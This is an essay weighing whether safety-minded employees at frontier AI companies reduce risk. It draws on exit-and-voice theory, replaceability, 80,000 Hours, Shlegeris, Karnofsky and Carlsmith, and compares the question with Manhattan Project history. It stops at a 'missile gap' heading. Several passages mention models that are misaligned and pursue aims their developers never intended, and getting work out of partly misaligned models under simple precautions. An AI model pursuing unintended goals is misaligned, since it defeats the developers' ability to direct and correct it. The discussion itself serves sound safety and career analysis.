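# Do safety-minded staff inside AI companies improve outcomes? The evidence from AI and from nuclear history

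## What the question is, and the background it needs

Safety-minded staff, or insiders for short, work for an organisation that builds a dangerous technology and give high priority to preventing its harms. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models employ many such people. Some took the job because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and believe the company will behave better with them in it. Some of the physicists and engineers who worked on American nuclear weapons from the 1940s onwards held a similar belief, and historians can now study the results.

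The general claim is that safety-minded staff improve the conduct of an organisation that builds a dangerous technology. People who argue about it often treat three questions as one: whether insiders change decisions, whether the changed decisions reduce harm, and whether that reduction outweighs whatever the insiders' own work adds to capabilities, meaning the power of the technology.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company persuades her managers to hold back a new model for a month of extra testing. If the managers were going to wait anyway because a data centre was late, she changed nothing. If she did change the decision, the delay may still have achieved very little, perhaps because the testers found no flaw that anyone went on to fix, or because a less careful rival released a similar model during the delay. Even if the testers found and fixed a serious flaw, the engineer's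 other work could have offset the benefit. She spent the other eleven months of the year making the model follow instructions more reliably, which made it safer in one respect but also easier to sell, and the sales paid for a more powerful model.

How much that last drawback matters depends on whether faster progress in AI is bad, which people dispute. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, guessed in a 2023 review of jobs at AI companies that broadly advancing capabilities is probably harmful because it leaves society less time to prepare. It also called the line between capabilities and safety research extremely fuzzy, and listed reasons why some faster progress might help, for example that it could keep less cautious projects out of the field. Someone who thinks faster progress is good on balance can ignore this drawback and only needs to ask how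 safety-minded staff affect decisions and harm.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most writing about dissent in organisations uses terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). The book distinguishes two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or state: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means speaking up to get the fault put right. Loyalty, a person's attachment to the organisation, makes people stay and argue when they would otherwise leave. For example, a researcher who thinks her company has cut its safety tests short might write to the board (voice) or resign (exit), and loyalty would lead her to write before resigning.

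Hirschman worried that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining). In his examples of Nigeria's railways and American public schools, departures did little to make managers improve the service, but they removed the customers who cared most about quality and were most likely to complain. Similarly, if an AI company's most worried employees resign and it simply replaces them, it could lose its critics without changing course. Hirschman also remarked that American officials are reluctant to resign in protest at policies they oppose, which is a reason to doubt that insiders will resign publicly.

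The threat of leaving can make managers listen. Leverage is an insider's power to impose losses on the employer, for instance by leaving when skills are scarce. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) took the idea from research on labour bargaining, where each side's power depends on how much the other side would lose if they failed to agree and how well it could bear its own losses. AI specialists were in a strong position by that measure. Belfield cited a press report that even those with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and he quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet". His best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract at Google. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

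The timing is consistent with staff having had leverage, but we can't tell from it how much Google's managers feared losing staff and how much they feared bad publicity. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still relies on Belfield's explanation, which combines scarce talent with a shared culture among AI workers. That scarcity can end, and it never applied to all AI workers. A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning has leverage that a contractor who labels data does not.

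People who cannot easily leave may also have more influence than this suggests. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, looks back at Hirschman's book after fifty years and objects to theorists who concluded that power comes only from being able to leave easily. He argues that people with few ways to leave have more reason to organise and speak up, and that managers learn from them what is wrong, not only that someone is unhappy. Those theorists wrote about people choosing between suppliers of public goods, so applying his argument to employees is a bit of a leap. But it is possible that a physicist whose security clearance ties him to one laboratory complains more usefully than a programmer with four job offers.

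### Counterfactuals and replaceability

A counterfactual here is what would have happened without the insiders. Suppose a company with a safety team tests each model for three months, but would have done so without the team because its customers insist on it. Then the team did not make the tests longer.

Replaceability is the narrower question of how much of the same work someone else in the post would have done. In the standard example, from 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but another surgeon would have performed most of them had she turned down the job. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives a similar example, in which a charity worker saves ten lives a week but the next applicant would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves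 one more life a week.

This argument appeals to people who suspect their jobs are harmful, because it seems to shrink the harm to almost nothing. 80,000 Hours wrote its article largely to stop readers from using it that way, and apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version. The argument establishes only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, so the remaining harm could still be large. If someone turns a job down, the employer may fail to fill it at the same salary or may hire someone noticeably worse. If they take it, the person who would otherwise have been hired does something else, which has its own effects. Anyone who uses the argument to excuse capabilities work also has to apply it to safety work, where another keen candidate may be available.

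An insider often differs from her replacement more in scruples than in skill. In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a family to support, who can have a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such qualms and will probably push the research harder. Williams held that George's commitments still give him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill accepted this for George but denied that it generalises. He pointed to Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money from them to save 1,200 Jews.

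But Schindler ran his factories, while George would have been a junior chemist with a supervisor. It is unclear how long he could have deliberately worked slowly before somebody noticed. He might also have stopped wanting to. MacAskill conceded that colleagues can corrupt a person's ideals, and 80,000 Hours warned that staff at AI companies may change their minds without hearing an argument they would endorse. This is usually called value drift, a gradual change in priorities caused by surroundings rather than arguments.

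Safety-minded staff are also harder to replace as a group than individually. A company that loses one safety researcher can hire the runner-up. If every safety-minded applicant stayed away, the company would have to fill the posts with people who care less about safety or leave them empty. So safety-minded staff could matter a great deal as a group even if almost none of them matters individually.

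### Four positions an insider can hold

George's trouble was partly his rank, as it is for many real insiders. A researcher's findings affect the organisation only if somebody acts on them. A safety engineer builds protection into the product, such as a lock that keeps a bomb from arming or a filter that blocks a model's dangerous answers, and once the product ships with it, nobody needs further persuading. An adviser tells those in charge what they should do. A decision-maker with formal authority can approve or forbid something by signature or vote, and others have to comply or openly break the rules.

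OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews tests of new models and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of companies' published safety rules, quotes provisions under which the company documents the group's reasoning and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. These provisions give other staff a basis for objecting if the leaders overrule the group, but no power to stop a release. The review gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture because the company's policy on raising concerns did not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

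80,000 Hours similarly told prospective employees that they will probably not influence many specific decisions unless they are very senior or could become so. It added that they might still become part of the organisation's "conscience", and that criticism carries more weight from someone who is good at the job. This is plausible, but it means that an insider on a capabilities team gains influence by doing capabilities work well.

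### The AI companies and the worried people in them

An AI company, or lab, is one that trains the most capable AI models. The main American and British ones are OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021; Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

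People were worried about advanced AI before most of these companies existed. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which had over 8,000 signatures by Belfield's count. Many of the people who were worried saw the new organisations as part of the solution. Even in 2020, Belfield listed OpenAI among the research groups that the AI community had set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society, though a footnote added that it had since become a company with a non-profit mission.

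By 2023 the standard reasons for joining an AI company were that safety researchers could work on the newest models, learn skills and make contacts, and have some say in how the company governed itself. The larger hope was that a careful company at the front of the field might prevent a catastrophe that a careless one would cause. 80,000 Hours judged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "reasonably inclined towards safety" at the time, but said it was not sure. Pay and prestige drew people too. Since the same job offers these along with the chance to work on safety, it is hard to tell from outside, and perhaps from inside, which motive led someone to take it.

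### The nuclear chronology

One reader responded to that review by asking whether the charity would also have recommended jobs on the Manhattan Project. The reply was that the cases differ, because nuclear weapons did harm on the whole while a careful AI project might greatly reduce the risk of disaster. That may be right, but nuclear history is still the longest available record of expert employees trying to restrain their employers. However, AI researchers can quickly take their skills to a competitor, which wartime bomb physicists could hardly do.

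In August 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction that December, and from 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Los Alamos tested a bomb in July, and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

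Congress then moved the programme from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947. Its five commissioners had formal authority, while its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, could only advise. After the first Soviet test, in 1949, the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with the weapon in January 1950. The commission stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance in 1954.

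Three weapons laboratories did the technical work over the following decades. Los Alamos and Livermore designed nuclear explosives. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos. Sandia, which grew out of Los Alamos in the late 1940s, engineered the rest of the weapon, including the parts that arm it and those that keep it from going off by accident. The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw all three until Congress abolished it in 1974, and the Department of Energy has overseen them since 1977.

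After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower appointed James Killian as his science adviser and set up the President's Science Advisory Committee, which lasted until President Nixon abolished it in 1973. While the committee existed, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in a 1963 treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and a 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. Belfield cites the scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty as an example of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an analysis of a problem and carry it into government. The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992, and a treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

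### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories are the richest evidence on this question. Letters and minutes can show who warned whom, who changed his mind, and what order went out the next day. They rarely show what would have happened without the insider, and people write up only the cases that left a trace. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. Over 90% had worked inside the organisation, just 13% reported anonymously, and between 43% and 57% damaged their career prospects. Random selection keeps the researchers from picking their favourites, but it can't include people missing from the lists, such as an employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem or one whom everybody ignored. If anonymous reporters attract less notice, their true share is higher than 13%.

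Interviews and surveys reach some of those quieter people, but they record perceptions, and few people like to think their years in a job made no difference. Current employees may also hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which considers how outsiders could check that companies follow their own safety rules, gives several reasons for this: staff benefit financially when a model ships or the company's value rises, they worry about breaching confidentiality agreements, and they may fear legal consequences. Anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what the contracts allow would ease the fear. They would do less to correct for people's wish to justify their own work, which affects former employees as much as current ones.

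Comparisons between companies can't easily show whether safety staff improve outcomes. If the company with the most safety staff also tests its models most carefully, the staff may not be the reason. Founders who care about safety hire such staff and also pay for such tests, and applicants worried about safety choose companies that already seem careful. There are too few companies to adjust for this well statistically. Comparing one company before and after a group of insiders left removes some of the differences between companies, but people tend to leave when a company is already changing direction.

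The harm itself is harder to measure than any of this. No nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and no country has used one in war since August 1945. This record is consistent with insiders having prevented a disaster, but also with luck. In most cases, therefore, the evidence shows only an intermediate result, such as a lock on a warhead, a treaty or a delayed release, and how much that improved safety is a matter of judgement.

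## The arguments for joining and for staying out

80,000 Hours has grown warier of jobs at AI companies since its 2023 review. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, introduced a revised version and said that events of the previous year had made the charity more concerned. The verdict is still "it's complicated", but the reasons have changed. The 2023 list of advantages included the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards. The current text of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), last substantially revised in August 2024, lists pay and prestige instead. It also adds the drawback that money and colleagues can make it harder to think objectively about the risks. The charity now tells readers that influencing a company's decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" for joining.

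The charity still thinks that some jobs at these companies are among the most useful anywhere, namely technical safety research, some governance work, writing rules for releasing models safely, and information security. It advises against nearly everything else, from training larger models to sales and human resources, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. Its position is therefore closer than it looks to that of people who say nobody should join, since both would discourage most applicants.

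### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Safety researchers inside a company have access to stronger models than the public does, as well as more computing power, unpublished information and experienced colleagues. They can also share their results more easily with the people who train the next model, who work in the same building. Critics reply that this research often makes models more useful as well as safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours grants that this technique helped developers control their models and arguably sped up the whole field. The charity guesses that much alignment research (research on getting models to do what people intend) still reduces risk on balance, though experts disagree sharply about which research does.

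Insiders can also make precautions practical enough for other companies to copy. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on risks from advanced AI, listed this first among three ways for a leading company to reduce risk, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His example was a set of filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Anthropic had to work to make the filters function, and then work harder to make them practical. His second way is competition over reputation. If a responsible company finds it easier to recruit, its rivals have a reason to become more responsible. The third is to tell the world what the newest models can do and how people use them, which helps even if no rival changes anything.

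Karnofsky is hardly neutral. The charity discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, has a large financial stake in the company, and co-founded the charity's largest funder. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more detached version of the case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explained in November 2025 why he was giving up a job at a foundation to help decide how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, largely because a leading company can do useful things that others can't, such as setting good habits for the industry or backing regulation with some authority. But he is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing these things even when they would cripple its business. That is a big qualification, because a company might take actions that do little harm to its business without any safety-minded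 staff.

Arguing inside the company looks less promising. Some opponents of joining say a newcomer would have to gain influence without losing her own views, push the organisation against its commercial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Few people manage all of this. 80,000 Hours adds that someone who argues badly can do harm by making colleagues think the case for caution is weak. It hopes, more modestly, that worried staff might act as a company's conscience.

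Insiders can also warn outsiders. People have more reason to believe a company that reports its own product is dangerous than a campaigner who says the same. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should therefore choose with some care which alarms to raise. Individual employees can raise the alarm too, but sceptics see three problems with relying on them. Companies may show the most worrying results only to senior staff. A whistleblower can usually speak out only once, so she has a reason to wait for a clearer case and may wait too long. And a clear case may never come, because evidence that alarms specialists can fail to persuade politicians. A reader replying to *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) added that an irresponsible company might stop its researchers from publishing evidence of risk or from looking for it, but conceded that such a company might also dismiss research done elsewhere.

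The last route is to be someone whose departure would hurt the company, which mostly favours people who are good at capabilities work. People who aren't safety-minded can use it too. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had fired partly over concerns about his honesty.

### Ten people with little support

Most of these routes depend on the company at least wanting to be careful. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, considered what safety-minded staff could do at a company that doesn't. In his scenario, the company is in a hurry and mentions AI risk now and then, but does not take misalignment seriously, meaning the danger that models pursue aims their developers never intended. Ten employees do take it seriously. They have little political capital, and they keep their jobs because firing them would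 be more trouble than letting them carry on. So their precautions have to use little computing power and barely affect anyone else's work, because managers will undo anything that slows another team down. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially.

Far more worried people would be outside the company than in it, and some of them could prepare precautions for the ten to install. The best way to divide the work depends on how close the competition is. If the irresponsible company is clearly ahead, careful companies behind it may do more good by developing safety research that it can adopt than by perfecting their own models. If several companies are about equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own employer, because people at other companies can do the research that benefits everyone.

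Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. In his view, one more person adds much less at Anthropic, because so many people there would try to introduce sensible precautions. He thinks someone might still go there to do research that other companies can use.

Taken at face value, this suggests that a safety-minded applicant should pick a company she doesn't trust. 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is nearly the opposite, that it is much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams to deal with them. Carlsmith acted on something like that rule. He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors, though he accepted that this added to a worrying concentration of safety-minded people in one place.

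The type of job explains much of the difference. The charity guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however irresponsible the company is, but that working in communications at an irresponsible company is not. Shlegeris is thinking of people who can install a precaution mostly by themselves. Someone who needs the managers' cooperation, or whose work strengthens the whole company, has to care much more about who the managers are.

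Several readers thought Shlegeris was too optimistic about what the ten could get done. One, drawing on experience at Google, said there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. In a company of more than a thousand people, this reader said, even finding out what another team is doing means bothering somebody. The one possible exception the reader named was checking afterwards how the company had used its own models, which might annoy few enough people to be tolerated. Someone else objected that Google's systems are more complicated than most.

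They also disagreed about resources. Shlegeris imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, although they would make up only 1% of its researchers if it had about 1,000. A supporter of the 3% figure argued that the ten could get more than their share because some of their projects would be so plainly reasonable. The sceptic from Google estimated 0.3%, because managers would presumably value the ten's projects less than other people's. But the sceptic also thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work, so the tenfold gap between the estimates may matter less than whether anyone lets the ten use their results.

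Who the ten are also matters. The same sceptic expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and a defender of the scenario conceded that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Even skilled people could be shut out. The company might keep its teams from seeing one another's work, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI systems take over enough of the work, the leaders could also run the most dangerous project with a handful of trusted colleagues, and the ten might not know it exists.

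### What the job adds to the danger

80,000 Hours still says the main reason not to work at an AI company is that the work speeds up AI progress and leaves less time to prepare. It thinks most jobs there have this effect, including jobs in fundraising and sales, but that training larger models on more data probably has the most. Adapting a finished model for customers has less effect, because the next generation of models depends mainly on scale, data and better algorithms, although good products attract the investment that pays for all three.

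One reply is that a single person adds very little. An expert the charity consulted noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more capabilities researcher would increase that number by about 1/6,000, and might learn enough to be far more useful to safety later. The charity is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical work, and a small share of a very large harm can still be large.

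Another reply is that slower progress now could mean faster progress later. If chip production continues while research stops, developers could suddenly have far more computing power than they have learned to use safely, a situation known as a hardware overhang. The charity also concedes that its older argument for speed, that it keeps reckless projects out of the field, works only if some company is particularly careful.

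Karnofsky considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress, but thinks the loss of safety work would outweigh it. He said the same withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed progress more, though still only moderately, and that people were not doing much with the extra time back then. His interviewer suggested that around 2019 the field had only a few companies, whose leaders were more worried, so if one had slowed down, the others might have too.

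This argument clears Karnofsky's own employer of blame, which is a reason to check it but not to reject it. It also doesn't settle whether people worried about AI helped start the rush they can no longer stop, as many critics believe they did.

On replaceability, the charity now adds that a company hires the applicant it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, she would probably do more harm than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case an extra person means more work gets done. And someone who believes a job is harmful has an ordinary moral reason to refuse it, even if someone else will certainly do it.

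Safety work can also do harm through safety-washing, in which a company uses safety staff or safety language to look responsible without changing its conduct. A company can point to its safety researchers when it recruits idealistic engineers or asks legislators to let it regulate itself. Defenders answer that a company that only wanted good publicity could buy it more cheaply than by employing people who talk about extinction. That seems true of publicity aimed at the general public, but not of publicity aimed at the engineers the company most wants to hire, some of whom care about the risk of extinction.

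Carlsmith tried to limit the problem by publishing his disagreements. He wrote that companies like Anthropic are building technology that has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. One reader said the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The essay makes his position clear to anyone who reads it, but more people will hear that someone known for worrying about AI risk joined Anthropic than will read his reservations.

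### What the job does to the person

People who join an AI company spend their days with colleagues who mostly believe in it. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that staff will describe the company's good works sincerely, but that the company has selected those staff for believing in its decisions. 80,000 Hours also advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success.

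Carlsmith relied on two protections against value drift. He had published his main views before joining Anthropic, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. He refused to promise that his views would not move towards his colleagues', since he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is fair, because colleagues can be right, but someone whose values had drifted would trust their own conclusions just as much. His earlier writing at least lets other people compare his later views with the ones he held before he joined.

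Another objection is that employees can't speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith called bad. It has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Carlsmith negotiated his own terms before he started. He needs approval to write about his work at Anthropic, but may publish on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A well-known author can get such terms more easily than a junior engineer can. Carlsmith still expected some informal pressure, and said that losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave.

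Pay is harder to deal with. These companies pay well and reward people for staying, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees leave later than they think they should. Much of the pay comes as shares, so an employee who argues for delaying a profitable model is arguing against her own financial interest. Outside investors in AI have a similar conflict, but Carlsmith noted that an insider is better placed to act on it. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable even if he left or the shares lost their value. Karnofsky's answer was that a non-profit's main asset is its neutrality, which he could not offer because of his marriage.

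Some employees plan to give much of the money away, which the charity counts as a point in favour of high pay. Such plans weaken the selfish motive but do not remove the conflict of interest, because an employee who wants to fund good causes with her shares still has a reason to hope that the price goes up.

### Whether the companies can succeed at all

Some opponents of joining think no company will learn to align superhuman systems before somebody builds them. If they are right, one more safety researcher hardly changes the odds, and her work mainly helps the company justify continuing to build them.

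Carlsmith grants much of this. He thinks the best available plan is either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us, which he considers far below what a prudent civilisation would accept. He supports a worldwide halt on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until people understand much better how to build it safely. But most versions of a halt only buy time for safety research, so he thinks somebody should be learning how to do that research well. He also thinks insiders can help bring about a halt, for example by sharing evidence of danger. One reader replied that Carlsmith could have worked directly for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and its rivals, and that someone with his skills might have achieved a lot that way. Carlsmith had said he was unsure whether he could do more good elsewhere.

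Karnofsky is more hopeful and puts the chance of things going well at about 50%, even if the world remains reckless. His hope rests on a period when AI systems are about as capable as people and only partly misaligned. Developers could then get useful work out of them with fairly simple precautions, and a few months of that work might equal millions of person-years of research. Nobody has yet seen safety research speed up on that scale.

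The difficulty of alignment also matters: safety-minded staff make the most difference if it is hard enough that moderate extra effort decides the outcome. If alignment is close to impossible in the time available, their research is wasted and their only effect is to speed up AI development. If ordinary commercial engineering is enough to solve it, the company would have succeeded without them.

### A worked model

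A simple formula shows how these considerations combine for one person:

net effect = (S − S′) − (C − C′) × h − O

S is what she would contribute to safety in the job, and S′ is what her replacement would contribute. C and C′ are how many days she and her replacement, respectively, would speed up capabilities. h is the harm from each day of speed-up, and O is the value of her best option outside the company. S, S′ and O are in the same arbitrary units of risk reduction, and h is in those units per day. All the numbers below are invented.

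| | Set 1 | Set 2: better replacement | Set 3: speed-up more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her safety contribution (S) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Replacement's safety contribution (S′) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Her speed-up in days (C) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Replacement's speed-up in days (C′) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm per day (h) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best outside option (O) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Net effect** | **+1** | **−1** | **−1** |

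In the first set, she should take the job because she adds 4 to safety beyond what her replacement would, loses 1 through faster progress, and gives up 2 by not working elsewhere. The second set differs only in that the runner-up is nearly as good as she is, and she should turn the job down. She should also turn it down in the third set, where the runner-up is as weak as in the first but each day of speed-up does three times the harm. With the first set's other numbers unchanged, she should also turn the job down if her outside option were worth more than 3.

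Someone who believes that this company's progress makes the world safer would give h a negative value. If h is −1, the second set totals +1, so two applicants who agree about everything else can reach opposite decisions because only one trusts the company. This is why Carlsmith and his critics spend so long on whether Anthropic as a whole does good, even though he says the answer would not settle the matter for him.

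If someone is perfectly replaceable, both brackets in the formula become zero and only −O remains, so she should go wherever else she can do some good. People who say their job does no harm because anyone could do it are therefore unintentionally arguing for leaving.

The formula treats its entries as independent, but they are often related. A researcher who is much better than her replacement at making AI models follow instructions will probably also speed up capabilities more, so a large S often comes with a large C. The formula also leaves out what she learns in the job and uses later, which 80,000 Hours thinks can matter more than direct effects early in a career. And it ignores what the rejected applicant does instead. 80,000 Hours considers replaceability too hard to model to carry much weight, but in the second set a difference of two points in S′, which nobody can measure, changed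 the answer.

### How departures affect those who remain

In that model, each person's contribution doesn't depend on who else is there. Suppose instead that a precaution works only with at least five people. One person then makes a difference only if exactly four of her colleagues are there. Say she has nine colleagues, and each has an independent 50% chance of still being there in a year. The chance that exactly four remain is about 25%. If each has a 90% chance of staying, the chance of exactly four drops below 0.1%, because the team will almost certainly have enough people without her. If each has only a 20% chance of staying, the chance of exactly four is about 7%, because the team will probably be too small even with her.

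These numbers are also invented, but they fit Shlegeris's advice fairly well. One more person matters little at a company with plenty of safety staff but a lot at one where the team is barely large enough. The advice may also have a limit, since staying on alone may achieve nothing if the work needs five people.

In real teams, whether one person leaves depends partly on who else has left. Imagine a team of ten in which one person leaves for a better job. A second was willing to stay only with all nine colleagues, so he leaves too. A third needed eight, a fourth needed seven, and so on until everyone has left, although only the first had a reason to go besides the other departures. If the fourth had needed only six colleagues, the departures would have stopped with seven people still there. A team can therefore look stable for years and then collapse, and outsiders could not have distinguished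 it beforehand from one that would have lasted.

Departures can also help the people who stay. Managers who have just lost three researchers may give the fourth what she asks for, though they may equally decide that worried people are unreliable. A public resignation can also warn outsiders. One of Shlegeris's readers argued that the people who left knew more than outsiders do about whether staying could work, and concluded that it couldn't. But Shlegeris said that most of those he had talked to had left because they found the company very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and that most had not criticised it directly afterwards. Other readers named several former OpenAI employees who had criticised the company directly.

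### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Evidence can't show whether it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone, even for someone whose work makes that less likely. Many of the other disagreements are about facts.

Karnofsky and his critics disagree about how much safety-minded people have sped up AI, and how much their withdrawal would slow it. One test is how long others took to reach the same results independently after safety-minded researchers made an advance. A gap of a few months, rather than several years, would support Karnofsky.

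Shlegeris and the sceptic from Google disagree about whether a small group can introduce useful precautions without getting in anyone's way. Organisations' records of what engineers proposed, who objected and which proposals survived could help settle this, and older organisations have opened some of theirs. Similar records are needed to test Karnofsky's hope that careful companies lead others to take more care. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced those OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted over the following year. The dates fit, but it would take drafts and testimony to show whether the rivals were copying Anthropic or responding to the same pressure from governments.

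Researchers could measure value drift by surveying people before they join a company and again two years later, and comparing their answers with those of people who turned down an offer and were surveyed at the same times. To study the effect of pay, they could ask employees with large and small shareholdings to judge the same proposed release. Both studies would need the companies' cooperation, and the second might embarrass them.

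A worried employee deciding whether to stay when her colleagues leave can best judge by what happened to safety teams after earlier departures. She can check whether the company filled the posts, whether the team kept its computing power, and whether managers still delayed a release when the remaining staff asked them to.

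## Scientists who joined because they feared a race

In London in 1933, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. He tried to keep the idea secret for six years before he asked the American government to work on an atomic bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that he told few people and gave his patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

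Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction before he knew which element could sustain one. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. When the news spread in January, three other physicists thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilard persuaded one of them, Enrico Fermi, to hold back his results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April 1939. By the end of April, German officials had called scientists to a secret meeting about uranium.

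Once secrecy had failed, Szilard wanted the United States to build an atomic bomb first. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt with help from fellow Hungarian refugees Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, and Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. The letter was tentative about the weapon, warning that such bombs might prove too heavy for aircraft, in which case a boat might have to carry one into an enemy port (Library of Congress, 2020). Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered it in October, after war had broken out. Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action," according to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives*.

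Other refugees reasoned similarly. In Birmingham in early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily. The true figure was much higher, but their estimate made a bomb look feasible. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. They urged Britain to start work at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later said he had spoken up because the idea was fairly obvious and some German had probably had it too.

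### What Germany was doing

The scientists were right that Germany had started. The German army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, set up a nuclear section in June 1939, two months before Einstein signed the letter. But the project stayed small. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) puts its staff at under a hundred and its cost at about a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, Army Ordnance had to concentrate on weapons that could be ready within about nine months, and began to hand the project back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, listened to the physicists and concluded that Germany would not have an atomic bomb during the war.

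The Americans began racing in earnest only that September, when the Manhattan Project got the highest priority for supplies. The Germans had decided about three months earlier not to race.

Haydn Belfield argues that the scientists' main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. In his view, the United States would not have made such an effort unless leading physicists had called for it and joined it. At its peak the project took 0.4% of national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union caught up within four years, largely by spying on the Americans. Belfield thinks countries might have found it easier to agree on controls if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death. He wrote this as a warning to people worried about AI, some of whom have helped found companies to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

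Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. But Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb.

### The missile gap

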